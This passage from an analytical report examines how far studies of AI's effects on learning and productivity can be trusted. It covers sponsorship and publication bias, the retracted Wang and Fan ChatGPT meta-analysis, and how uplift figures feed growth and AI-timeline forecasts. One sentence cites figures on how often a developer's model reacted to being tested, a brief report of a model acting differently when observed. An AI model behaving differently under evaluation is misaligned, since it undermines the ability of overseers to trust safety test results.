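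The Exchange could help, because outside academics have their own reputations to protect. OpenAI lists 14 researchers or teams in the first group, including economists at Berkeley, Chicago and Columbia. The researchers control their study designs and analysis but must share interim findings and coordinate publication with OpenAI, which will check their work for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". Privacy checks are reasonable, but "context" could mean almost anything. The call for proposals doesn't say what happens if the researchers and OpenAI disagree. Under the teenage research programme, grant recipients must send OpenAI a final report but don't have to publish anything.

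Journals also decide what gets published, and their editors and reviewers can have conflicts of interest. In Bak-Coleman and colleagues' sample, editors with recent company ties handled 35% of the papers that had academic editors, and the published papers disclosed none of those ties. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the journals' rules covered. Some of these ties were weak, such as having written a paper with a company employee a few years earlier, but a declaration of no competing interests still doesn't establish that authors have none.

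### Do company-linked studies report larger effects?

Nobody appears to have tested whether AI studies' results differ by who funded them. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, Coupé and Wu (2025) compared more than 1,000 estimates from 45 studies by method, industry, AI tool and type of outcome. Maier and colleagues compared studies by six characteristics. Neither team describes a comparison by funding, although somebody could add one to either dataset with fairly little work. The result might be hard to interpret, because company studies may also differ in their settings and tools, and Maier and colleagues had only 14 productivity studies to compare.

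Medicine has much more evidence. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies:

| Outcome | Sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Result favours the product | 1.27 times as often | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusion favours the product | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 |
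| Conclusion agrees with the results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If half of independent studies favoured a product, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Standard measures of study quality did not explain the difference, and sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping participants or staff from knowing who got which treatment. A company study of AI can therefore pass a standard quality checklist and still deserve less trust than an independent one. The last row is also a reason to read a company study's results before its summary.

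The ratio of 1.27 measures how often results were favourable, not how large the effects were. Nineteen of the papers had information on effect sizes, but they reported it too differently for Cochrane to combine. Companies may also invest in products that are more likely to work, which would produce favourable results without any bias. *The Influence of Industry Affiliation on Randomized Controlled Trials of Platelet-Rich Plasma*, however, found no link between company ties and conclusions in trials of one treatment for arthritic knees.

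Applying the medical figures to AI is also risky because the two industries work differently. Drug companies usually need a regulator's approval to sell a product, and regulators can demand evidence that the company would rather not show. AI companies seldom have to provide such evidence about their products' effects on productivity or learning. But anyone can subscribe to a chatbot and test it, while outsiders can rarely test an unapproved drug.

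Educational products are a closer match for AI tutors. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) used a US government collection of the more rigorous studies of teaching programmes. Among studies of the same programme, the average effect was 1.7 times as large when the developer had run or paid for the study. Better products can't explain this difference, because the programme was the same. The comparison rests on a fairly small set, since an early draft had 18 programmes with both developer and independent studies, according to The Hechinger Report.

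If AI tutors followed the same pattern, an effect of 0.30 standard deviations reported by a company would correspond to about 0.18 in an independent study (0.30 ÷ 1.7). That is a useful starting point for a school with no better estimate, but individual studies will differ, and the factor of 1.7 comes from programmes that mostly didn't involve AI. Wolf and colleagues also found some evidence that developers withhold disappointing results. A study's design can affect its results too. In one reading study, the researchers dropped struggling students who hadn't finished the programme but kept similar students in the comparison group.

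### Interests outside the AI companies

People who don't sell AI models also have interests. Pangram has an interest in AI detection and Prolific has one in online surveys, so it mattered that outsiders found patterns similar to theirs.

METR and Apollo Research need developers' permission to test unreleased models, which gives them a reason not to offend those developers. A developer that grants access can still control the evidence, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's assessment. But safety groups also have an incentive to report alarming results, which attract attention and donations. METR's work on programmers is reassuring on this point, because after reporting a slowdown, it published estimates that pointed to a speedup.

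Critics deserve the same scrutiny. Cunningham now works at METR, and SiliconANGLE's *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026) names him as an organiser of a July 2026 letter urging policymakers to steer AI more actively. These views may have influenced his account of OpenAI, or he may have formed them partly because of what he saw there. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises an article that called for more evidence before major AI regulation, because five of the article's 17 authors had undisclosed company ties. *Pitfalls* argues for regulation, so discrediting the other side helps its case, but readers can check the ties for themselves.

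Academics have reputations to defend even when no money is involved. Acemoglu and Autor had publicly praised Toner-Rodgers's paper, so they had a reason to ignore the doubts about it, but they took those doubts to MIT.

Evidence that goes against its publisher's interest usually deserves extra weight. Coupé and Wu found that only two of their 45 studies reported no significant effect in the abstract, and one of these was a trial of Copilot whose lead author, Jenna Butler, works at Microsoft. Anthropic's figures on how often Mythos 5.2 reacted to being tested weaken the company's own evidence that the model is safe. Potkalitsky notes in *What Are We Buying When We Buy an AI Tutor?* that Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, has acknowledged that the first version of its AI tutor changed learning less than many people had hoped. Khan had less to lose by admitting this about an old version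 than about the current one, but a separate controlled study also found no significant advantage over using Google or paper.

It can be hard to tell which findings go against a company's interest. A forecast that AI will replace many workers may alarm the public, but investors can also read it as a sign that the product is powerful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often warned about white-collar jobs, and David Sacks, then a White House adviser, accused the company of using fear to get rules that suited it. A company's warning about jobs therefore deserves less extra trust than its report that a product didn't work.

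### How much to discount a favourable result

Suppose a study has an 80% chance of a favourable result if the product works and a 20% chance if it doesn't. A favourable result is then four times as likely when the product works. A reader who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the product works should raise that to 80% after seeing a favourable result.

Now suppose the sponsor runs three studies and releases only a favourable one. The reader will see a favourable study unless all three fail:

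chance if the product works = 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992

chance if it doesn't = 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

The ratio is 0.992 ÷ 0.488, or about 2 to 1. The discount grows with the number of studies the sponsor could have run:

| Studies run | Odds in favour of "works" | Chance that it works, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 2.0 to 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
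| 10 | 1.1 to 1 | 53% |

The published study may be flawless in every case. Readers usually don't know which row applies, but they can average over the possibilities. If the sponsor is equally likely to have run one study or three, the odds are about 2.6 to 1 ((0.8 + 0.992) ÷ (0.2 + 0.488)).

Advance registration tells readers how many studies to expect. If a public register lists three and the other two turn out to be unfavourable, the evidence changes direction:

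(0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.25

The three results together favour "doesn't work" by 4 to 1. Three positive results would favour "works" by 64 to 1, so a company with a good product also gains from registering its studies. Registration stops a sponsor from choosing the best outcome or date afterwards, provided someone compares the paper with the plan. But it can't reveal a study that nobody registered. Wolf suspects that some developers call a failed trial a "pilot" and leave it unpublished.

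Access to a published study's data helps outsiders catch false results, though it doesn't reveal studies that were withheld. Suppose their reanalysis overturns half of the false favourable results but only 5% of the true ones. A favourable result that survives is then 1.9 times stronger as evidence (0.95 ÷ 0.5), which raises the ratio from about 2 to 1 to nearly 4 to 1.

Outsiders who can get their own data can run a study that the sponsor can't withhold. If that study has the same error rates, a favourable result multiplies the odds by four again, from 2:1 to 8:1. This assumes that the two studies don't share a flaw, such as the same biased model grader. It also assumes that the outsiders would have published an unfavourable result, so readers of studies from OpenAI's Exchange need to know whether the company could have stopped publication.

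## Correcting inflated averages across many studies

A sponsor that releases only its favourable results makes one product look better than it is. The same bias can affect a whole field without any sponsor, if researchers don't submit disappointing results or journals reject them. A meta-analysis then averages only the studies that were published.

### How selection raises the average

Suppose AI tutoring truly raises test scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and many teams test it with about 22 students in each group. With groups that small, each estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.3. To be statistically significant, a result has to reach 0.59 (1.96 × 0.3), almost three times the true effect. About one team in ten will get a result that large by chance. If journals publish only those results, the average published effect is 0.73.

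The figure follows from the shape of the bell curve. The cut-off of 0.59 lies 1.29 standard errors above the true effect. At that point a standard bell curve has a height of 0.173, and the area beyond it is 0.098:

published average = true effect + standard error × (height ÷ area)

0.2 + 0.3 × (0.173 ÷ 0.098) ≈ 0.73

Larger studies are much less vulnerable, because the true effect alone takes them closer to significance:

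| Students per group | Standard error | Share of studies published | Average published effect (true effect 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.30 | 10% | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 17% | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 52% | 0.28 |
| 800 | 0.05 | 98% | 0.20 |

A meta-analysis of 50 published studies from the top row would still give an average of about 0.73, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.81, even though nobody in this example cheated or made a mistake. Real selection is rarely so strict. If journals also published one in five of the other results, the average in the top row would be 0.35, still 75% too high.

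### Finding and removing the bias

Researchers look for this bias with a funnel plot, which shows each study's effect size against its precision. Large studies should cluster near the true effect, while small ones should scatter evenly on both sides, forming a funnel. If small studies with poor results are missing, one side of the funnel is thin. Egger's test checks for the same pattern statistically by testing whether less precise studies report larger effects.

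Regression goes a step further and estimates what an enormous study would have found:

effect size = corrected effect + slope × standard error

The corrected effect is the value of the line where the standard error is zero. Fitting this line to the first three rows of the table gives 0.05, well below the true 0.20. This estimate is too low because selection hardly affects large studies, so the real relationship flattens as the standard error shrinks. Using the square of the standard error allows for some of that flattening and gives 0.24, slightly too high. Researchers usually use the straight line to test whether there is any effect. If there seems to be one, they use the squared version to estimate its size.

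Selection models instead estimate how likely each kind of result was to be published. In the milder example above, 1,000 teams would produce 98 published significant results, averaging 0.73, and 180 published insignificant ones, averaging 0.14. If only a fifth of the insignificant results were published, each of the 180 stands for five, and counting them that way brings the average back to 0.20. In practice nobody knows the fraction, so the model has to estimate it, for instance from a sudden drop in the number of results just below the significance threshold. When journals publish no insignificant results at all, the model has little data for that estimate.

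All of these methods can treat a real difference as bias. A small study may find a larger effect because its tutoring was better, since a team with 20 students can watch over each of them and a programme for 2,000 can't. Regression would then remove part of a genuine benefit from the estimate.

Some popular checks instead reassure people too easily. In *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025), Egger's test gave a strong warning for outcomes in the "qualification" category. The researchers still concluded that their main findings were safe, partly because of two other checks. Trim-and-fill, which mirrors existing studies to fill in those that seem to be missing from the funnel, added none. The fail-safe N, which is the number of unpublished studies with an average effect of zero needed to make the overall result statistically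 insignificant, was 4,583.

Even a field with no effect at all could produce a number that large. If AI did nothing and journals published only significant positive results, 50 published studies would have a fail-safe N of about 5,000, far above the 260 that the usual rule sets as the threshold for safety (five times the number of studies, plus ten). Yet only 2.5% of studies would reach significance in the positive direction, so about 1,950 unpublished studies would exist, and adding them would bring the average down to zero. The calculation goes wrong because it assumes that the missing results average zero, when removing the significant positive results would leave the rest with an average slightly below zero.

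*Meta-Analysis with JASP, Part II* (2025) is a guide to free software for RoBMA, a more cautious method. The software fits many models, which differ in whether they include a real effect and whether they include publication bias. It then averages their estimates, giving more weight to the models that predicted the data better. The result still depends on which models are included, but it doesn't depend on any single correction alone.

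### A popular result and its retraction

In May 2025 Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a meta-analysis of 51 studies of ChatGPT in education. It appeared in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a journal from the publisher of *Nature*. They reported a standardised mean difference of 0.867 for learning performance, which would put the average student with ChatGPT above about 81% of the comparison group. They also suggested that governments could introduce policies to promote ChatGPT in education. According to GovTech's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026), the paper had 492,000 accesses and 270 citations.

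Selection inflates averages most when studies are small, and most of these were. GovTech reports a criticism by the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi that 33 of the 51 studies had fewer than 35 students in the ChatGPT group. If their comparison groups were about as small, their standard errors were at least 0.24, which puts them near the top of the table above.

Six days after the original appeared, František Bartoš and colleagues posted a reanalysis of the same data, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*. They found that the effects shrank greatly after correction and that the evidence for a benefit disappeared. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis of AI in mathematics teaching, gives the corrected figure as 0.37. A positive estimate is compatible with a lack of evidence if its uncertainty range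 includes zero.

The paper also had more basic problems. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*, by Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic of the Arctic University of Norway, describes data extraction errors and inconsistent reporting. The two corresponded with Wang and Fan for two weeks without resolving anything, then asked the journal to consider a retraction. According to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026), they objected that Wang and Fan had not weighted the studies properly, had mislabelled several, and had included one that was already retracted. They also objected that the paper's own forest plot, a chart of each study's effect and the overall average, pointed to an effect nearer 0.5 than 0.867.

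Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, examined the individual articles and found more problems. One article duplicated another on the list, one had no comparison group, and one was itself a meta-analysis. Bartoš and colleagues started from Wang and Fan's data, and correcting for publication bias does not fix such errors, so even the 0.37 is doubtful.

The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, almost a year after publishing it. 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026) quotes the notice, in which the editor cites "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" and says the authors had not responded to correspondence about the retraction.

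No public evidence shows that AI use caused these errors, and neither the retraction notice nor the published accounts of them mention it. Language models make similar mistakes when they extract data from papers, but so do people in a hurry. Tuomi noticed that Wang and Fan had used the same search terms as an earlier meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues, including its spelling mistakes, which suggests haste more than automation. Nobody can rule AI out without an explanation from Wang and Fan, but the available evidence points to the faults of a fashionable field, as it does for the MIT student's paper.

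### Sixty-seven meta-analyses together

Many other meta-analyses had reached similar conclusions. *A Meta-Review of AI-Powered Chatbots and Their Impact on Learning Outcomes* combined 12 of them and found a large average effect of 0.74. Agreement among meta-analyses is weaker evidence than it seems, because they often cover the same studies. Lawson and colleagues found that 31 of Wang and Fan's 51 articles were also in the review by Deng and colleagues, which reported an effect of 0.70. If the published studies are a biased selection, every meta-analysis that averages them is biased in the same direction, and so is a meta-review that combines those averages.

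In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* (2026), Bartoš and colleagues therefore analysed the individual results, 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses, and found strong evidence of severe publication bias. Their corrected standardised mean difference was 0.196, about a third of the uncorrected figure, which must have been around 0.6. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.000 to 0.323, meaning that the average effect has a 95% probability of lying in that range if the model is right. The lower limit is exactly zero because some of the models they averaged assume no effect.

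An average of 0.196 would be a modest but useful benefit if every school could expect it. The prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new setting is expected to fall, shows that no school can. It ran from −1.521 to 1.908. If effects roughly follow a bell curve, the middle of this interval and its width give the share of settings with a negative effect:

middle = (1.908 − 1.521) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.19

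standard deviation = (1.908 + 1.521) ÷ (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.87

Zero is 0.22 standard deviations below the middle (0.19 ÷ 0.87), so about 41% of settings would have an effect below zero. By the same arithmetic, about 36% would have an effect above 0.5 and 21% below −0.5.

These percentages describe results in the research literature, which vary partly because some are wrong. An effect of 1.9 would put the average student above 97% of the comparison group. Hardly any teaching achieves that, so some of the extreme values are probably errors, such as a standard error copied as a standard deviation. But if errors accounted for half of the variance, the share of settings with effects below zero would fall only from 41% to 38%. A school can't tell from the average whether its own effect will be below zero, and Bartoš and colleagues could not identify any type of use that helped consistently.

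They also found no substantial difference between studies published before and after 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so if researchers' use of generative AI were the main reason for inflated results, the later studies should show more inflation. This is decent evidence that the problem predates chatbots and doesn't depend on them.

An average that stayed the same before and after 2023 can't show that generative AI adds nothing. The earlier studies mostly tested older kinds of software, so changes in the true effect and in the inflation could have cancelled out. For example, an average of 0.6 could combine a true effect of 0.2 with an inflation of 0.4 before 2023, and a true effect of 0.3 with an inflation of 0.3 afterwards. Readers also can't tell from publication dates which researchers used AI, and chatbots could help people produce many more weak studies without making the typical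 one weaker. A better test would compare recent studies that used AI for measurement or analysis with similar studies that did not.

### Unequal teaching and assisted tests

Corrections for publication bias adjust for missing studies, not for flaws in the published ones. If every group with ChatGPT also received extra feedback worth 0.3 standard deviations, studies of every size would overestimate ChatGPT's effect by that amount. The funnel plot would be symmetrical, and these corrections would not change the average.

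Lawson and colleagues checked how common such differences were in the studies behind the two best-known ChatGPT meta-analyses. They asked whether both groups had the same kind of teaching, practice for the test and time to learn. Two people coded every article independently, and they were lenient when methods were similar. For example, they counted the teaching as matched if one group got feedback from ChatGPT and the other from a teacher.

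| | Deng and colleagues | Wang and Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons examined | 63 | 46 |
| Matched on teaching, practice and time | 6 | 3 |
| Clearly unequal on at least one | 20 | 17 |
| Not enough information to tell | 37 | 26 |

When the teaching was clearly unequal, the difference favoured ChatGPT in 18 of 19 cases in the first set and 16 of 17 in the second. About three in ten comparisons in each set had only a label, such as "lecture method", for what the comparison group did.

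In Deng and colleagues' set, students with ChatGPT did significantly better on a direct test of learning in 27 comparisons, but only one of these was clearly fair. That doesn't prove that unequal teaching produced the gains, because none of the nine comparisons with no significant difference was clearly fair either, and so much information is missing that the pattern is hard to interpret.

Some of the tests measured how well students performed with AI rather than how much they had learned. In seven comparisons from Deng and colleagues' set and eight from Wang and Fan's, students in the ChatGPT group could use it during the final test. In one translation study, they used ChatGPT to translate the test passage while the comparison group worked by hand. AI distorted this evidence because of how researchers set the test, not because they used AI in their own research.

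The distinction can change the conclusion completely. Maier and colleagues, whose meta-analysis of programming covers learning as well as productivity, found ten studies that measured exam performance after students had learned with or without AI. The average effect was 0.14, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.47. Splitting the studies by the exam rules gave two very different results:

| Exam rules | Effect on exam performance | 95% confidence interval |
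|---|---|---|
| AI allowed | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |
| AI not allowed | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |

Only three of the ten studies allowed AI, so the 0.76 is imprecise, but the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. The overall 0.14 averages the answers to two different questions and isn't a good answer to either. An employer who will let new programmers use AI may care about the first row, while a university that wants students to understand their code should care about the second.

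Even tests that students take without AI vary in how much they show about learning. The commentary *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights* found that only 12% of the studies in two recent meta-analyses used standardised achievement tests, and 10% used real-life outcomes such as course grades. Many of the others may have used tests that researchers wrote to match their own lessons. Such tests can favour those lessons, just as a company's own test can favour its product.

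### Is productivity research less inflated?

Coupé and Wu collected 1,161 estimates of AI's effect on productivity, expressed as percentage changes, from 41 of their 45 studies. The simple average was 26.2%. Their preferred estimate was 16.7%, the source of their headline figure of 17%. It gives more weight to precise results and accounts for several estimates coming from the same study. The average depends heavily on the method. It falls to 1.5% if AI is assumed to have the same true effect everywhere, because a few very precise estimates then get most of the weight. Coupé and Wu reject that assumption because the studies cover work as different as coding, advertising and customer support.

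Authors also choose which results to put in their abstracts. Twenty of the studies gave a percentage there, and these percentages averaged about 33%. Someone who reads only the abstracts will therefore see an average about twice as favourable as the 17%, even if no study is missing.

The funnel plot had more estimates on the favourable side than on the unfavourable side, which suggests publication bias. Coupé and Wu then tried both forms of regression. The one using the standard error lowered the estimate from 16.7% to 7.4%, while the one using the squared standard error left it at 16.7%. They followed the usual convention, kept the second figure and concluded that there was little evidence of major bias.

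That conclusion seems too confident. The straight line can correct too much, as it did in the tutoring example, but the slope Coupé and Wu found was clearly different from zero. The line also fitted the data much better by the measure they had used to choose their weighting method, although that measure isn't always reliable for comparing different regressions. A range of 7% to 17% represents their evidence more fairly than 17% alone. This range applies to single tasks, so a worker who uses AI for half of a job would gain less overall.

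Maier and colleagues' 2026 meta-analysis is narrower. It covers 23 studies of programming with 27 effect sizes, including 14 studies with 16 effect sizes on productivity. The average productivity effect was 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58. Egger's test showed strong asymmetry in the funnel plot, but trim-and-fill added no studies. Maier and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may reflect real differences between studies. This is plausible because laboratory experiments found much larger effects than field studies, and such a difference can make a funnel plot lopsided. However, the trim-and-fill result is only weak evidence that the average isn't inflated, and they report no corrected average.

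Their ratings of study quality also suggest some inflation. Studies with a lower risk of bias had an average effect of 0.08, compared with 0.50 for the others. With so few studies, the difference was not statistically significant, but it is large enough to matter if it is real.

| Evidence | Average before correction | After correction for publication bias | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
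| AI and learning (Bartoš and colleagues, 2026) | About 0.6 | 0.196 | About a third |
| ChatGPT and learning (Wang and Fan's data) | 0.867 | 0.37 | 43% |
| AI and mathematics learning (Strohmaier and colleagues) | 0.52 | 0.50 | 96% |
| AI and productivity (Coupé and Wu) | 16.7% | 7.4% or 16.7% | 44% or 100% |
| AI and programmers' productivity (Maier and colleagues) | 0.33 | No corrected average | Unknown |

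The shares in the last column can be compared, even though percentages and standard deviations cannot. Education research as a whole looks more inflated than productivity research, where the correction removes between nothing and just over half of the average. One likely reason is that 33 of the 41 productivity studies assigned AI at random, while many education studies compare whole classes that a teacher or researcher chose. The comparison is tentative because the teams used different corrections, and RoBMA might give a lower figure for Coupé and Wu's data than either of their regressions did.

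Researchers also reported using generative AI as a research tool in 13 of Coupé and Wu's 45 studies, in some cases to grade work or classify observations. Coupé and Wu used ChatGPT to extract estimates from tables, with what they call mixed success. They don't report whether those 13 studies found larger effects than the rest. Someone could check this with their data, which would be more informative than comparing studies from before and after 2023.

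### Replies in defence of the larger estimates

The mathematics row in the table is the best evidence that AI can have a sizeable effect on learning. The November 2026 version by Strohmaier and colleagues covers 37 studies with 6,061 participants. They used RoBMA, as Bartoš and colleagues did, and estimated the probability of publication bias at only 27%. They also screen studies more strictly than most. If a study contains impossible numbers or nonexistent references, they question its authors and exclude it if they get no reply. In the latest version, they removed one study because they had misjudged its comparison group, and another because it had used a different team's data without saying so.

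A well-defined question and careful screening may therefore produce a more trustworthy average than pooling studies of everything called AI. But the corrected average of 0.50 has an interval from 0.00 to 0.72, so the evidence is less secure than the small correction suggests. Effects also vary a lot. If they again follow a bell curve, with the spread that Strohmaier and colleagues report, about 18% would be below zero. The average was 0.68 when AI supplemented a teacher's lessons and 0.09 when it replaced the teacher, although only four studies tested replacement. In the 12 studies that assigned individual students at random, the average was 0.35.

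Strohmaier and colleagues cite a much lower corrected effect, 0.076, from a wider review of science, technology and mathematics teaching, *Evidence of Impact and Interpretational Limits of Generative AI in STEM education*. They think the difference may come from their own focus on mathematics and their selection rules, but nobody has tested this.

Supporters of classroom AI can also object to the demand for identical teaching. A school adopts ChatGPT along with a way of teaching with it, and if the combination works, the school may not care which part produced the benefit. This is a reasonable answer when a study describes the combination well enough for another school to copy, but not when the report leaves out what either group did. A school might also get the same benefit more cheaply by giving students the extra feedback without the chatbot.

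The most common reply is that old studies tested weak models. Strohmaier and colleagues give the example of a February 2025 review that discussed weaknesses in ChatGPT's mathematics that later versions have mostly overcome. AI has improved enormously since most of these experiments, so the true effect today could well be higher than the corrected averages. This is a reason to doubt that 0.196 applies to current systems, but it doesn't support figures like 0.867, which came from the same old studies. Later improvements in AI don't close the gap that publication bias created between the effects published in those studies and the true ones.

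The data so far show no clear improvement with newer models. Strohmaier and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.42 for studies with models from 2022, 0.52 for 2023 and 0.74 for 2025, with a dip in 2024, and they call the evidence for a trend inconclusive. Maier and colleagues found that their average effect on programmers' productivity stayed about the same as they added studies from 2022 to 2025. That average would be slow to reflect a change, because it combines each new study with all the earlier ones. If ten older studies average 0.3 and four newer ones average 0.5, the combined average rises only to 0.36.

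Better models may also not help if students use them to avoid the work. A chatbot that solves every problem correctly is more useful for explanations, but it also makes it more tempting to just ask for the answers. Only one of the 37 mathematics studies used a model from 2026, so researchers can't yet say which effect is larger with the systems students have now.

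## Using the evidence in forecasts

Most studies of AI follow no more than a few hundred people, who use whatever model is available at the time. Forecasters turn the results into predictions about whole economies and AI itself. The arithmetic is usually simple enough that a reader can replace a doubtful number with a corrected one and see how much the forecast changes.

### From task savings to economic growth

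Growth forecasts often use a version of Hulten's theorem, a rule from 1978 for adding up savings across an economy:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

If AI cuts the cost of 5% of all tasks by 20%, the economy becomes 1% more productive (0.05 × 0.20). Doubling either number doubles the gain, so an error in either causes a proportional error in the forecast.

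Daron Acemoglu applied the rule in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He averaged the results of two studies to get a labour saving of 27%, then multiplied it by labour's 57% share of costs to get an overall cost saving of 15.4%. (Coupé and Wu describe the 57% as the share of jobs exposed to AI, which is a different quantity.) Acemoglu concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by a total of 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. This implies that AI would affect only about 4.6% of tasks by value (0.71 ÷ 15.4).

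Two studies are a weak basis for a forecast about a whole economy. Using Coupé and Wu's average of 17% lowers the 0.154 to 0.097 and the ten-year gain to about 0.45%. Using their lower corrected figure of 7.4% reduces the gain to 0.19%. These results are only illustrations, because their average includes improvements in quality, and a 17% rise in output per hour reduces the time a task takes by slightly less than 15%.

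*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses the same rule and estimates a productivity gain of 19.9% over ten years, 28 times Acemoglu's figure. It counts all the tasks that AI could affect, which are also 19.9% of the total, whereas Acemoglu's result implies 4.6%. It also assumes a productivity gain of 175.1% on those tasks, by projecting that each year of progress in AI will cut the time for a task by another 8%.

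That 175.1% is a rise in output per hour, whereas Acemoglu's 27% is a saving. The difference hardly matters for small effects, but it does here. Someone who produces 2.751 times as much per hour saves 64% of the time on each task, and forecasters can enter this speedup into the rule in three ways:

| How the speedup enters the rule | Value | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 64% | 7.2% |
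| Natural logarithm of the speedup | 1.01 | 11.5% |
| Rise in output per hour | 175.1% | 19.9% |

Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, so a better experiment wouldn't settle which row to believe.

Anthropic used logarithms to forecast that AI could raise US labour productivity, or output per hour, by 1.8% a year. By that calculation, the effect over ten years is roughly the same as making 11% of paid work five times as fast and leaving the rest unchanged. Claude estimated both the time savings and how workers divide their week, for example that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. Timing people at work could correct the estimated savings, but any mistakes about how they divide their week would remain.

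The logarithm of a fivefold speedup, an 80% saving, is 1.61. In the earlier example where Claude overestimated the time without AI and missed some checking, the true saving was 27%, which has a logarithm of only 0.31. If every task needed the same correction, and the share of tasks stayed the same, the forecast would become:

1.8% × (0.31 ÷ 1.61) ≈ 0.35% a year

The saving falls to a third of its original size, but the growth forecast falls to a fifth.

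Anthropic later lowered the 1.8% estimate to between 1.0% and 1.2% to account for tasks at which Claude failed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Also accounting for essential tasks that AI can't speed up lowered it to between 0.6% and 0.8%. Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, so the correction for failed tasks depends on a model grader. Multiplying that correction by the one for time savings would count some problems twice, since people spend part of their checking time dealing with failures.

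Anthropic also assumed that the whole economy would adopt AI within ten years, which may be too optimistic. But it made the forecast too low by assuming that AI would never improve on the models of late 2025 and would save no time on tasks missing from its sample. Anthropic says the figure isn't a prediction.

### From uplift to a date

Forecasts of AI progress use uplift because AI that speeds up AI research should bring better AI sooner. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, tries to predict when companies will build an "Automated Coder". This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

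Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a simple version of the group's model. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so they track uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 that AI made coding at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

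log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. Changing only the starting uplift gives these dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | METR's second trial, new recruits | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 times | METR's second trial, returning developers | May 2029 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
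| 4 times | Survey of Anthropic staff | September 2027 |

The first two dates are probably too late, because the trial began a year earlier and developers withheld tasks from it. But such errors change the model's dates fairly little. Halving the gain delays the result by one doubling, or five months, so the first and last rows are only about two and a half years apart, even though the gain in the last row is 75 times the gain in the first.

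Errors in the doubling time can matter more. If the gain doubled every eight months, the Automated Coder would arrive in June 2029 even with an uplift of 2 today. The evidence for the doubling time comes mainly from surveys in which Anthropic staff reported an uplift of 1.25 and, seven months later, 4. The gain therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey covered an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

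If staff always report twice the true gain, the estimated doubling time is still right and the forecast date moves by only five months. But if the first survey was accurate and the true uplift at the second was 2, not 4, then the gain doubled twice in seven months instead of 3.6 times. The forecast then has both the wrong starting point and the wrong trend.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, also uses uplift as an input. Kwa assumes that AI could do between 25% and 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026. If people do the remaining tasks and AI's share takes almost no time, the uplift is 1 ÷ (1 − share automated), or between 1.33 and 2. Varying the share within that range changes the forecast date only modestly. The forecast depends more on how much better AI must become to automate further tasks, and on how quickly improvements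 get harder to find. Kwa suggests repeating uplift studies over time to help measure the first of these. A rough study repeated every year would be more useful for this than one very precise study.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier because of a single estimate. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. They now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this only a 50% chance of happening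 before 2029.

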